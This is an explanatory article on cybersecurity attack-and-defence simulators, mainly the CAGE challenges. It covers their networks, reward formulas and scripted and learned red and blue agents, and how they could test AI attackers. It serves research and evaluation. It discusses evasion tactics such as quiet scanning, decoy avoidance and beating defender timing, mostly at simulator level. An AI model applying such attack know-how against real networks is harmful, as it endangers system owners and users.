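# Scripted and learned attackers and defenders as opponents in AI cyber capability tests

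## How attack-and-defence simulators for cybersecurity work

A cyber gym is a simulator in which software agents attack and defend a model computer network turn by turn and receive a numerical score. Researchers use these simulators mostly to develop programs that could respond to a network intrusion without waiting for a person. The attacker is called the red agent and the defender the blue agent, after military and industry exercises in which a red team looks for weaknesses and a blue team defends against it. Some gyms also have green agents, which simulate ordinary users and whose harmless activity can look like an attack.

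The network can be a simulation or an emulation. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) defines a simulated network as a finite state machine written in code. The program stores a condition for every machine and a rule for how each action changes it. An exploit changes a machine's stored condition from "scanned" to "compromised" with some probability, without breaking any real software. An emulated network consists of virtual machines running real software, and attacks on it run in real time.

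That difference in speed is a large part of why so much of this research uses simulation. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an attempt to train an attacker on a small virtualised network where one game lasted 20 to 30 minutes. A million such games, played one after another, would take roughly 40 to 60 years. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working company network either. The evidence that a learned defender could work therefore comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated testbeds.

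### The CAGE challenges

Rice and colleagues call the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges the most used of these simulators. The challenges come from a group within The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They all run on one open-source simulator, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). The *Call for Submissions* (2022) for the second challenge, issued by Australia's defence research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the purpose as supporting AI methods for autonomous cyber operations and attracting AI researchers who are not security specialists.

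There have been four CAGE challenges, with dates listed on TTCP's *cage challenge* page and in the rules of the latest one. In CAGE 1 (August 2021 to February 2022), a single defender protected a small enterprise network. CAGE 2 (April to July 2022) kept that task but gave the defender many more actions. In CAGE 3 (September 2022 to February 2023), a team of defenders protected a network of drones. In CAGE 4 (February to May 2024), five defenders protected a larger enterprise network whose machines and services varied randomly from game to game.

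CAGE 2 has attracted the most study. By October 2024, researchers had tried more than 30 methods on it, according to *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024). It is also small enough to explain completely, so it is the running example here.

### The CAGE 2 network and the attack on it

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that supports a factory. Its 13 machines are divided into three subnets, which are sections with limited connections to the rest of the network. The first subnet holds five user machines of little importance. The second holds three enterprise servers and the machine from which the defender works. The third holds three operational hosts and the attacker's target, the operational server, which must keep running for the factory to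 function.

The game begins after the break-in. Red starts every episode with root access, that is, full administrative control, on a machine called User 0, and no action of the blue agent can remove it from there. The defender's job is therefore containment. From User 0 the attack proceeds in five steps:

1. Red discovers which machines exist on a subnet.
2. It probes one of them to learn what services the machine runs, for example which ports are open.
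3. It exploits a weakness in one of those services and gets onto the machine, usually with the rights of an ordinary user and occasionally with root at once.
4. It escalates its privileges to root. This step always works unless the defender has evicted the attacker first.
5. On the operational server, it carries out the action called Impact, which disrupts the service.

Red has to repeat the middle steps as it moves inward. According to the Alan Turing Institute's developer guide to the game, which Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page reproduces, Red can reach Enterprise host 1 from User 1 or User 2, and Enterprise host 0 from User 3 or User 4. Both routes then go through Enterprise host 2 to the operational server. Red therefore has to take over four machines, each normally needing a probe, an exploit and an escalation, so around a dozen turns pass before it can act on its target, even if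 nothing goes wrong.

CAGE 2 supplies three red agents. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route, while Meander explores subnet by subnet. Sleep does nothing, to test whether a defender can avoid intervening when there is no attack.

### A turn, and what the defender can see

On each turn the blue agent picks one action. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, analyse a single machine closely, or set up a decoy, a fake service that delays an attacker and reveals its attempts. It can also use Remove to evict an attacker who has not yet reached root, or Restore to return a machine to a clean state whatever access the attacker had. Kiely and colleagues count 145 possible choices. That is consistent with 11 targeted actions (eight kinds of decoy, Analyse, Remove and Restore) for each of 13 machines, plus doing nothing and monitoring.

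Each side chooses its action based on the state before the turn, without seeing the other's choice, so a defender that waits for clear signs of trouble is always reacting to the previous turn. When the two actions conflict, fixed priorities decide the outcome. According to the guide on Ecosyste.ms, if Red escalates on a machine in the same turn that Blue acts on it, Blue's Restore overrides the escalation but Remove does not.

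The defender also has to act on incomplete information. In the formal model that Hammar and colleagues derived from the CAGE 2 source code, every machine has a true intrusion state (unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under root control). The defender sees neither this state nor the attacker's action, only an activity reading for each machine, which legitimate clients also affect. This makes the problem a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the actions, but the player has to act on a belief about the present state. In practice, the blue agent receives a string of 52 bits, four for each machine. The green agent's ordinary work sets off some false alarms, and some real intrusions leave no mark.

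### The reward

After every turn the simulator computes a reward for the blue agent. Kiely and colleagues give it as

R = −0.1 × (hosts held − 1) − servers held − Restore used − 10 × (impact)

where "held" means that Red has root access, "Restore used" is 1 if the defender restored a machine on that turn and 0 otherwise, and "impact" is 1 if Red disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from the number of hosts because User 0 always belongs to Red and the defender can do nothing about it.

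If Red holds one server and three user hosts (User 0 and two others) on a turn, Blue uses Restore, and no impact occurs, Blue's reward for that turn is −2.2. Blue loses 0.1 for each of the two user hosts other than User 0, 1 for the server and 1 for using Restore. The best possible reward is zero.

These numbers shape what counts as good defence. Restoring a user host loses as many points as letting Red keep it for ten turns, so it improves the score only in a long game or when Red can use that host to reach the servers. Restoring a server makes up for the lost points almost at once. The score doesn't measure whether the defender noticed the attack, so an attacker that trips every alarm and reaches the operational server lowers the score as much as one that gets there undetected.

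The published rule and the running code do not fully match. The formula penalises Impact on turns when Red performs the action, but according to the guide on Ecosyste.ms, the penalty continues every turn until Blue restores the server. The difference should be small for the built-in attackers, which keep repeating Impact anyway, but a cleverer attacker could hit the server once and spend its remaining turns elsewhere. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) also found that only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a captured machine, and that the blue agent's observations missed intrusions on some hosts far too often. They released a corrected version, but results from the original software partly reflect these faults.

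### From one game to a final score

An episode is one complete game, and its score is the sum of the rewards from all its turns. CAGE 2 used episodes of 30, 50 and 100 turns. The organisers ran each submitted defender against each of the three attackers for 1,000 episodes at each length. The defender's final score is the sum of the nine resulting mean rewards.

Long games contribute most of a CAGE 2 score, which is the sum of the results from nine pairings. The organisers' baseline, a learned defender, scored −95.47 in total, according to figures reproduced by Wolk and colleagues, and −52.40 of that came from its two 100-turn pairings against B-line and Meander. CAGE 1 used the same nine pairings but averaged the results, according to the winning team's account, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so identical play looks nine times better in CAGE 1 than in CAGE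 2.

CAGE 4 keeps the terms used in CAGE 2 but changes the scoring. Under TTCP's published rules, the defenders lose points mainly when green agents cannot do their work or when they use a compromised service, and when Red carries out Impact. Actions now take different amounts of time. A Restore takes five turns, during which nobody can use the machine. The score is the mean over 100 episodes of 500 turns each. Rice and colleagues found an additional one-point penalty for every Restore, which the reward tables in the rules omit. A CAGE 4 score of −190 and a CAGE 2 score of −95 are therefore not on the same scale, and neither score measures how often the attacker got through.

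### How agents learn to play

Some agents in these gyms are scripted, meaning they follow rules that a person wrote. All three attackers in CAGE 2 are scripted. Most of the submitted defenders are learned agents, meaning they were trained with reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent has a policy, usually a neural network that turns the current observation into a probability for each available action. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher total rewards become more probable. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that CAGE 2 entrants used most, keeps each adjustment small. It divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1, often 20 per cent, the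 algorithm gives no credit for further change in the same direction. Without such a limit, one unrepresentative batch of episodes can ruin a policy that took a long time to learn.

An agent trained this way learns to do whatever raises its score. Cyber gyms typically use dense rewards, which give feedback on many states and actions along the way instead of only at the end. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, warn that dense rewards make a complex network easier to explore but can bias agents towards worse and riskier ways of defending it. The agent also learns only from the opponents it trains against. If they always attack the same way, the score gives it no incentive to prepare for other attacks.

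### Which side is on trial

All four CAGE challenges test defenders. The organisers fix the attackers (red agents) and rank the defenders (blue agents) that people submit. According to the call for CAGE 2, the package contained "red agents to test against and an example blue agent", and entrants had to implement the same methods as the example.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm. When the harm is breaking into networks, the roles reverse, and the evaluator keeps the defender fixed and tests the attacker. The simulation software allows this. Emerson and colleagues' package includes MiniCAGE, a simplified copy of CAGE 2 that runs up to about 1,000 times faster and can train red agents as well as blue ones. For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues list studies that use one or both of the publicly released defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, as a baseline.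 These studies include a red-teaming framework and an evaluation of a language-model attacker.

Design choices that were reasonable for testing defenders have different effects when the attacker is under test. The free foothold on User 0 let the organisers concentrate on containment, but it means that a red agent that reaches the operational server has shown only that it can spread through a network, not that it can get into one. The lack of a detection term in the reward also matters more, because an evaluator who wants to know about evasion has to measure it separately. In the challenges, a predictable attacker makes the defenders look better than they are. A naive defender would likewise inflate an attacker's results, and the one packaged with CAGE 2 was included to show entrants how to write their code.

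## What the built-in attackers do

The attackers included with the CAGE challenges are short programs, and their code and documentation show what they will do in almost any situation. The challenges use them to test defenders. They can also serve as a baseline in a test of an AI attacker, because an AI system that does no better than a short script against the same defender has shown little attacking skill.

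The CAGE 2 scripts decide which machine to attack next and what to do after a setback, but they never choose how to break in, which is a large part of an intruder's work. The script names a target, and the simulator's exploit action picks the technique from a ranking fixed in the code. The developer guide by Emerson and colleagues lists the options for each machine. On User 2 they are EternalBlue and BlueKeep, two well-known Windows flaws. On the operational server the only option is guessing passwords for SSH, a remote login service.

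### B-line

The B-line agent works through a list of 15 actions, moving to the next one after each success. A second list gives the step to return to after each possible failure.

| Step | Action | If it fails, go to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discover the machines on the user subnet | 1 |
| 2 | Scan the services of a random user host (User 1 to 4) | 2 |
| 3 | Exploit that user host | 3 |
| 4 | Escalate to root on it | 3 |
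| 5 | Scan the enterprise host it leads to (0 or 1) | 3 |
| 6 | Exploit that enterprise host | 3 |
| 7 | Escalate to root on it | 6 |
| 8 | Discover the machines on the enterprise subnet | 6 |
| 9 | Scan Enterprise host 2 | 6 |
| 10 | Exploit Enterprise host 2 | 6 |
| 11 | Escalate to root on it | 10 |
| 12 | Scan the operational server | 10 |
| 13 | Exploit the operational server | 10 |
| 14 | Escalate to root on it | 13 |
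| 15 | Impact, repeated for the rest of the game | 14 |

The prior knowledge that Kiely and colleagues describe is only the order in which to attack the machines. B-line still has to do reconnaissance, and six of its 15 steps are discoveries or scans, but knowing the order lets it avoid detours. It ignores the other three user hosts and the other enterprise host, and Emerson and colleagues note that it never touches the three operational hosts either. If every action works, Impact begins on turn 15, so an undefended network loses 160 points to Impact alone in a 30-turn game.

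B-line's only random choice comes at step 2, when it selects which enterprise host to attack. No later failure returns it to step 2, so it keeps the same route until the game ends.

CAGE 2 does not notify Red when Blue removes it from a machine or restores the machine. B-line responds only once an action fails, using the right-hand column, which is in effect a fixed guess about the cause. After a failed escalation, B-line exploits the same machine again. After a failed scan or exploit on a machine further into the network, it goes back and exploits the machine before that one.

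Suppose Blue restores the operational server while B-line is repeating Impact. The next Impact fails, and so does the escalation that follows, because Red no longer has any access to escalate. B-line then exploits the server, escalates and resumes Impact. The Restore loses Blue one point and, if nothing else goes wrong, gives it four turns without a new Impact.

A defender can do even better by making one step fail every time. If a decoy on the enterprise host keeps catching the exploit, B-line repeats steps 3 to 6 for the rest of the game. It never goes back to pick another user host, which would lead to the other enterprise host. A human intruder would look for a way around the obstacle after several failures, and most automated tools could too.

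### Meander and Sleep

Meander starts without a map. On every turn it runs through five kinds of action in a fixed order and takes the first one available:

1. Carry out Impact, if it has root on the operational server.
2. Discover the machines on a known subnet that it has not yet searched.
3. Scan a known machine that it has not yet scanned.
4. Escalate to root on a machine that it has exploited.
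5. Exploit a known machine that is not on its list of machines already exploited.

Emerson and colleagues add that within each kind, the option that became available first goes first. This queue produces the subnet-by-subnet search. When Meander takes over User 1, it learns the address of Enterprise host 1 and scans it at once. But User 2, User 3 and User 4 have been in the queue longer, so Meander exploits all of them before it attacks the enterprise host.

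Meander's thoroughness makes it slow. It has to scan, exploit and escalate on four user hosts, three enterprise servers and the operational server, which takes 24 turns. Two subnet discoveries take two more, so the first Impact can come no earlier than turn 27, compared with turn 15 for B-line. In a 30-turn game, that leaves at most four turns of Impact. A game of that length against Meander therefore mainly tests whether a defender can contain an intruder that spreads, and only marginally whether it can protect the operational server, which matters most.

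Meander uses its lists as memory. It adds a machine to the list of exploited machines when it attempts the exploit, before it has the result. If the attempt fails, the machine has to be removed from the list, because otherwise a single decoy could permanently stop Meander from exploiting that machine. Blue's countermoves change the lists only by making Meander's actions fail. When Blue restores a machine that Meander has listed as taken, Meander continues as if it still held the machine until an action that depends on it fails. Unlike B-line, it can work on other machines in the meantime, and its rules contain no randomness, so chance affects only the outcomes of its actions.

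Against Sleep, which never acts, a defender can lose points only through its own unnecessary Restores.

Neither active attacker, B-line or Meander, tries to hide. CAGE 2 gives Red only one kind of service scan, and according to Emerson and colleagues, Blue sees every scan. Red could still vary its timing by passing some turns, but both attackers act every turn, however many alarms they have set off.

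### The finite-state attacker of CAGE 4

CAGE 4 gave the attacker more actions, including a quiet scan, a check for decoys and a way to withdraw from a machine. The rules in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describe red agents that each use "a randomly selected strategy", but the scored games use a single class of attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent, and all the randomness comes from within that class.

Like the simulator itself, this agent works as a finite-state machine, with a stored condition for every machine that it knows about. CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview*, part of the challenge's documentation, lists nine:

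- K means that the agent knows the machine's address.
- S means that it also knows which services the machine runs.
- U means that it has access as an ordinary user.
- R means that it has root access.
- KD, SD, UD and RD mean the same, except that the agent has also discovered the other machines on that subnet.
- F means that the agent can make no further progress on the machine.

Three tables control the agent. One gives the new state of a machine after a successful action, another the new state after a failure, and the last the probability of each action in each state. The class documentation from CAGE Challenge sets out how they work together on a turn. The agent first updates the machine it last acted on, according to whether the action worked. It then adds any newly discovered machines and decoys to its records, and checks whether it has lost access anywhere. If its previous action is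 still running, it waits. Otherwise it picks one of the machines it knows, at random by default, and draws an action from that machine's row:

| State | Discover subnet | Loud scan | Quiet scan | Decoy check | Exploit | Escalate | Impact | Degrade service | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 25% | 25% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| KD | – | 50% | 50% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
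| S | 25% | – | – | 25% | 50% | – | – | – | – |
| SD | – | – | – | 25% | 75% | – | – | – | – |
| U | 50% | – | – | – | – | 50% | – | – | 0% |
| UD | – | – | – | – | – | 100% | – | – | 0% |
| R | 50% | – | – | – | – | – | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| RD | – | – | – | – | – | – | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The *Red Overview* presents this table as an example for people writing their own variants. The class documentation gives the same figures for FiniteStateRedAgent, so they are also its documented default. They are a better starting point for a variant than the code template further down the overview, which has different probabilities and includes a state, KS, that is not among the nine.

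In the failure table, a failed action never changes a machine's state. The agent also doesn't count its failures, so after ten failed exploits on a machine, it is as likely to choose another exploit there as it was before the first.

Unlike in CAGE 2, the agent here checks its connections every turn, so it notices an eviction without first having an action fail, and it updates the machine's state to match. It does not treat the eviction as a sign that someone is watching, and it keeps drawing its actions from the same table.

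### How long it takes to reach root

Take a machine in state KD, where the agent knows the address and has already discovered the subnet. It needs one scan to reach SD. In SD it exploits with probability 0.75 and otherwise checks for decoys, so on average it makes 1/0.75, or about 1.33, choices before the exploit. One escalation from UD then gives it root. The expected number of choices is

1 + 1/0.75 + 1 ≈ 3.3

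This sum assumes that a decoy check leaves the machine in SD, which the success and failure tables both confirm. It also assumes that every attempt succeeds, but under TTCP's rules, exploits have a "medium" chance of failure that depends on the technique, and an exploit aimed at a decoy always fails. If an exploit succeeds with probability p, the middle term becomes 1/(0.75p). If p is one half, the total rises to about 4.7 choices.

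Actions also take different numbers of turns. TTCP's list of actions gives one turn for a loud scan, three for a quiet one, two for a decoy check, four for an exploit and two for an escalation. With no failures, the path from KD to root takes about 8.7 turns of work on that machine. A sample game in CAGE Challenge's *Agents* instead shows five turns for a quiet scan, three for an exploit and one for an escalation, which would bring the total to about 7.7 turns.

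The random choice of machine causes the larger delay. In the sample game the agent soon has ten known machines to choose from, so it picks any particular one about once in ten choices. Reaching root on that machine would take about 33 choices, or close to 90 of the 500 turns by TTCP's durations. The agent can also still pick machines it already has root on, so as it takes over more of the network, it spends more of its time repeating Impact and Degrade on those machines and less on the rest.

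In the sample game, no defender is active. In 20 turns, the agent discovers the same subnet twice, scans five machines, exploits one of them, escalates to root and tries Impact. It repeats the discovery because new machines enter the records in state K, as if the agent had not yet searched their subnet, although it found them by searching it. The Impact can't succeed because the target is an ordinary user's computer, and Impact works only on servers that run a particular operational service. The table still allows the agent to try it on any machine where it has root.

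Two settings, both off by default, can make the choice of machine less arbitrary. One assigns each state a share of the choices, so a variant could concentrate on machines it has nearly taken. The other directs 75 per cent of the choices to servers. In the code printed in *Agents*, the agent recognises a server by its hostname, so this setting can't favour a server until the agent has learned its name. In the sample game, the agent's records have no hostname for newly discovered machines.

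### What the probabilities mean for stealth

From K or KD, the agent is equally likely to scan loudly or quietly. Under TTCP's rules, a loud scan has a 75 per cent chance of raising an alert and a quiet one 25 per cent, so the average scan has a 50 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, five scans all pass without an alert about 3 per cent of the time. An attacker that always scanned quietly would avoid an alert on all five about 24 per cent of the time, but would take five extra turns in a game of 500.

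The scans are the only red actions, apart from contact with decoys, for which TTCP's table lists a chance of an alert. An attacker can't skip them, because an exploit works only after a service scan, according to CAGE Challenge's *Exploit Remote Service*. The choice of scan is therefore the main decision about stealth in CAGE 4, and the built-in attacker makes it at random.

The probability of withdrawing from a machine is zero in every state that allows it, so the agent never gives up a foothold to avoid attention or because the machine has served its purpose. Its only form of caution is to check for decoys and take the ones it finds into account when it selects an exploit. The check misses half of the decoys and wrongly flags a real service 10 per cent of the time. From the SD state, the agent skips the check three times out of four and goes straight to the exploit.

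FiniteStateRedAgent sets a very low bar for evasion in a test of an AI attacker. A system with no skill at deceiving a defender can raise fewer alerts than the built-in agent just by reading the list of actions and always picking the quiet scan.

### Footholds that the attacker does not earn

CAGE 4 also lets the attack spread for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's decisions. Red starts on a random machine in the contractor network, which no agent defends, and always keeps a foothold there. In each subnet, a machine called server_host_0 holds the addresses of its counterparts in other parts of the network. In the *Red Overview*'s example, gaining root access to the contractor network's server_host_0 reveals servers in three other zones. Given enough turns, Red can reach that machine unopposed.

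Red can also gain access through simulated users, called green agents. Each time a green agent does local work, there is a small chance that it opens a phishing email, which gives Red access to its machine. Under TTCP's rules, Red can also gain a foothold when a user connects to a compromised service. In a sample turn printed in *Agents*, 14 green agents did local work. At that rate, a full game would include 7,000 such actions, and even a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance per action would result in about seven successful phishing emails.

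This is sensible for testing defenders, because real defenders also have to deal with intrusions that begin with a user's mistake. When the attacker is being tested, it adds luck to the result, because an attacker with poor judgement can gain a foothold in a well-defended zone when a simulated employee opens an email. An evaluator can set the simulator's phishing rate to zero, or run a passive attacker under the same conditions to count the footholds it gains without acting.

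### The random attacker and other variants

The simplest active attacker in CAGE 4, RandomSelectRedAgent, picks valid actions at random. In its sample game, it scans the machine it already occupies, discovers the subnet, escalates to root and degrades a service. On the fifth turn it withdraws from its only machine and does nothing more. The disable_withdraw setting prevents this withdrawal. The organisers write in a tutorial that the random agent "should be easy to defeat" and expect the finite-state agent to be harder, but this describes their design intention, not a measured result.

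DiscoveryFSRed is a finite-state variant that specialises in spreading through the network. Variants like this can change the probabilities and the priorities for choosing machines without changing the underlying procedure. The package also includes VerboseFSRed, which prints the agent's internal records, and LinearAgent, which carries out a list of actions that a person wrote in advance. LinearAgent is a testing tool, but it could help someone evaluating attackers because it can run one fixed attack against several defenders.

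Other gyms parameterise their scripted attackers differently. Yawning Titan, a simulator from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, represents the network as connected nodes. Dstl's *yawning titan.agents.fixed red* describes an attacker that tracks its current and previous positions and chooses among the nodes linked to its current one. Its actions also take a skill level and a success threshold as inputs. An evaluator can therefore vary the attacker's skill without rewriting its rules, although a higher skill level is not the same as better planning.

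The CAGE attackers search networks in quite different ways but respond almost identically to being watched. Some detect that they have lost a machine, but none becomes quieter, waits or changes its plan because a defender has reacted.

| Attacker | Prior knowledge | Randomness | Memory | Adaptation to the defender | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line (CAGE 2) | The order of machines on the shortest route | Picks one of four user hosts at the start | Its current step and chosen route | Returns to a fixed earlier step after a failure | None |
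| Meander (CAGE 2) | None | None in its rules | Lists of what it has scanned, exploited and escalated | Only through failed actions | None |
| Sleep (CAGE 2) | None | None | None | None | Takes no action |
| RandomSelectRedAgent (CAGE 4) | None | Every choice | Knows which actions are currently valid | None | By chance only; may withdraw |
| FiniteStateRedAgent (CAGE 4) | None | Choice of machine and action | A state for each known machine, and decoys found | Registers lost access and known decoys; its probabilities stay fixed | Quiet and loud scans equally likely; never withdraws |

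## What the built-in defenders do and what they can detect

CAGE 4 does not include a working defender to test an AI attacker against. Competitors had to build the blue agents themselves, so the CAGE Challenge documentation lists only a placeholder that takes no action and an interface for a person to choose the moves. CAGE 2 comes with a few short scripted defenders and a learned baseline. An evaluator who wants a stronger defender has to train one or use one that a competitor submitted.

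### The scripted defenders

The simplest CAGE 2 defender, Sleep, never acts, so an attacker's result against it shows what the attacker can do on an undefended network. Another defender, Random, chooses its actions at random. Of the 145 possible actions, 104 place one of eight kinds of decoy on one of 13 machines. If every action is equally likely, nearly three quarters of Random's moves are decoys, many of which do not fit the machine. It would also restore any particular server only about once in 145 turns, which is longer than the longest CAGE 2 game (100 turns).

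The third script, Heuristic Restore, uses only the Restore action. Wolk and colleagues note that it considers only the previous observation, so it resembles responding at once to a known alert. Suppose B-line exploits a user host on turn 3. Blue sees the alert after that turn and restores the machine on turn 4, just as B-line tries to escalate. The restore takes effect and the escalation fails, so B-line goes back to the exploit. This could repeat for the rest of the game, with Blue losing one point every two turns. In the organisers' runs the script lost far more than that, so the attacker evidently does get past it. A single exploit that raises no alert lets B-line escalate and move on. False alarms also use up Blue's turns.

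A script that responds to alerts with Remove should do worse, because its Remove comes on the same turn that the attacker escalates to root. The escalation takes precedence, and Remove has no effect from then on. According to the developer guide on Ecosyste.ms, Remove also fails when the exploited service runs as root or as SYSTEM, the Windows equivalent. The guide lists the operational server's SSH service as running as root, so Remove would not work on the most important machine. The original software reported every Remove as a success, even when it failed.

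Placing a decoy after a scan alert has a similar timing problem. B-line exploits a machine the turn after scanning it, and a decoy that Blue sets up on the same turn as the exploit comes too late. Meander scans all the user hosts before exploiting any of them, so the decoy goes up in time, but it can help only if the exploit takes account of services added since the scan.

Emerson and colleagues used three scripts (react-restore, react-decoy and sleep) to check that MiniCAGE behaves like the original game. They played each against B-line and Meander for 500 episodes of 100 turns, and the rewards in the two versions correlated almost perfectly. An evaluator can therefore run an attacker against these scripts many thousands of times with little computation, but an attacker that beats them may have learned only their timing.

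Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, another open-source gym, includes a defender that does not wait for alerts. At fixed intervals it scans a set number of machines chosen at random. If an intruder is present on one of them, the defender detects it with a fixed probability and reimages the machine, which means reinstalling it from a clean copy. With *n* machines, *k* scans per round and detection probability *p*, the chance of losing a particular foothold in a round is roughly

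*kp*/*n*

With 20 machines, two scans and a detection probability of 0.6, the attacker has a 6 per cent chance of losing a given foothold each round, so a foothold lasts about 17 rounds on average. This chance is the same however carefully the attacker behaves, so stealth doesn't help. The attacker can still beat this defender by moving quickly or holding several machines at once.

### Stronger defenders from the competitions

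CardiffUni, the team that won CAGE 2, submitted a hierarchical agent. Kiely and colleagues describe a selector that identifies the attacker and hands control to a specialist policy trained against it. The two built-in attackers are easy to tell apart. Both begin by discovering the user subnet and scanning a machine, but on the third turn B-line exploits that machine while Meander scans another. An unfamiliar attacker fits neither pattern, but the selector must still hand control to one of the specialists.

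Kiely and colleagues found that the winning agent used few decoys. It mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker before it could escalate. This seems to conflict with the developer guide, under which a Remove made in response to an exploit should come too late if the attacker escalates immediately. The agent may have learned to act before the alert, or the code may not work quite as the guide describes. We can't tell which from the published charts, because they show how often each agent chose each type of action but not when.

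Team Mindrake, which had won CAGE 1, also used specialists and a selector, but its best entry relied on six types of decoy. A decoy takes Blue one turn to set up and usually takes Red at least two turns to recognise. Kiely and colleagues also found that a defender's tactics can depend on the length of the game. The CardiffUni agent used more decoys in short games and relied more on finding and removing the attacker in longer ones.

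Wolk and colleagues at Apple combined many policies by vote. Their smaller ensemble contains seven PPO policies, trained with different settings and against different mixtures of the B-line and Meander attackers. Each policy proposes an action, and the ensemble takes the most popular one. In a tie, policies that scored better in earlier tests get more weight. The larger version combines five such ensembles, 37 policies in all, and needs about 28 milliseconds per decision. Voting can reduce the effect of a mistake that only one policy makes. It is less likely to help against tactics absent from training, and all the policies trained against the same two attackers.

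All these defenders receive the network as a fixed list of machines. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that changing the order of that list can make such a defender perform no better than chance. Their own agent receives a graph, with machines as nodes and communication between them as links. A neural network combines each machine's features with those of its neighbours, and after two layers each machine's description includes information from up to two links away. The agent then scores every action on every machine with the same learned weights, so when a machine is added, it can score the new actions without retraining. In one version the agent also receives a summary of the whole network, so that it can weigh threats on distant machines against each other.

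*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, presents CAGE 4 as a test of teams of learned defenders. Scripted defenders can compete there too. King and colleagues call their agent the best-performing "non-heuristic" policy in CAGE 4, which implies that at least one scripted defender did better. The PUNCH team entered a script that analyses and restores machines in rotation. Under TTCP's rules, a zone has between four and 16 machines and Analyse takes two turns, so analysing each machine in a zone once takes between eight and 32 turns. Each Restore adds five. If the rotation alone decides which machine comes next, an attacker has to finish its work on a machine before the defender gets there, and scanning quietly doesn't help it.

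### What raises an alert in CAGE 2

In CAGE 2, Blue sees every scan and most exploits. The guide on Ecosyste.ms puts the probability of detecting an exploit at 95 per cent, with a few exceptions such as SSH password guessing, which Blue always sees. That is the only exploit the guide lists for Enterprise host 0, Enterprise host 2 and the operational server. On the route through Enterprise host 0, three of the attacker's four exploits therefore always raise an alert, as do all four of its scans. An attacker cannot reach the operational server undetected through skill alone, although faults in the original software did prevent Blue from seeing some activity on some machines.

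The guide lists no signal for an escalation or an Impact. Analyse can partly fill this gap by showing with certainty whether an attacker has exploited the machine, but it uses Blue's whole turn. Blue's observation also records earlier exploits, with one code for an exploit detected on the last turn and another for older ones. Even with the green agent's false alarms, a defender in CAGE 2 usually has a good idea of where the attacker is. The defender's main difficulty is that it can act on only one machine per turn.

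Decoys work because the simulator picks the exploit from a fixed ranking. If a fake service ranks above the machine's real ones, the exploit targets the fake service and fails. According to the guide, services with lower numbers come first, but this order seems to be backwards. SSH password guessing has the lowest number, 0.1, and works on all three enterprise servers. If lower numbers did come first, no decoy on those servers would ever be attacked. But Kiely and colleagues found that Apple's larger ensemble relied heavily on one decoy, Femitter, against B-line.

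That choice makes sense if higher numbers come first, because Femitter, a fake file-transfer service, has the highest number, 7. It is also the only decoy that fits Enterprise host 2, which every route to the operational server goes through. A bug may have made it even more attractive, since Emerson and colleagues found that nothing could remove a Femitter decoy once it was in place.

An AI attacker in CAGE 2 doesn't choose the exploit, so it can't avoid a service that seems suspicious. If it keeps running into decoys, that may be because it planned badly and tried the same machine again. Its results therefore give almost no evidence of whether it could recognise a real decoy.

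### What raises an alert in CAGE 4

The CAGE 4 defenders get weaker evidence, because many scans raise no alert and ordinary users cause false alarms. TTCP gives each user's action (a "green" action) a 1 per cent chance of looking malicious. In CAGE Challenge's sample turn, 15 users contact a service and 14 do local work. At that rate, users cause about 0.29 false alarms per turn, or around 145 in a 500-turn game. An attacker that quietly scanned 40 machines, with a 25 per cent chance of an alert each time, would add about ten alerts. The attacker can therefore hide to some extent among ordinary users if the defender treats every alert alike.

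The standard observation also leaves out much of what the sensors record. For each machine, a defender receives two yes-or-no signals, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious network connection. The rest of its input covers the mission phase, the state of the firewalls and short messages from the other defenders. The alert behind the connection signal contains the address the connection came from, which would help a defender trace an attack to its source, but the standard observation omits it.

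TTCP's table lists no alert probability for exploits, escalations or Impact. The table may be incomplete, because it also lists no attacker action that triggers the suspicious-process signal. An evaluator who wants to measure stealth should check the code first, since an exploit that always raises an alert would affect detection far more than the choice of scan.

Decoys are the most reliable sensors in CAGE 4, because ordinary users never contact them. CAGE Challenge's *DeployDecoy* shows one in use:

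1. Blue sets up a fake mail service on a server.
2. Red scans the server quietly, with the scan's own chance of detection set to zero. Blue still receives a connection alert from the decoy.
3. Red tries to exploit the service and fails. Blue receives two more alerts, one for the connection to the mail service and one for an attempt to open a channel for controlling the machine.
4. Red learns only that the exploit failed. Exploits of real services sometimes fail too, so it may try again.

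Scanning quietly therefore doesn't protect Red from decoys. However, Red can still exploit any real service on a machine that has a decoy.

Red's check for decoys is unreliable. If one service in five is a decoy, a service that the check flags is a decoy with probability

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

A service that passes the check is still a decoy about 12 per cent of the time. A second pass lowers this to about 7 per cent if the checks are independent, but each check takes two turns. The built-in attacker runs the check only after a scan, when the decoy has already raised its first alert, so the check can only prevent the alerts that a failed exploit would cause.

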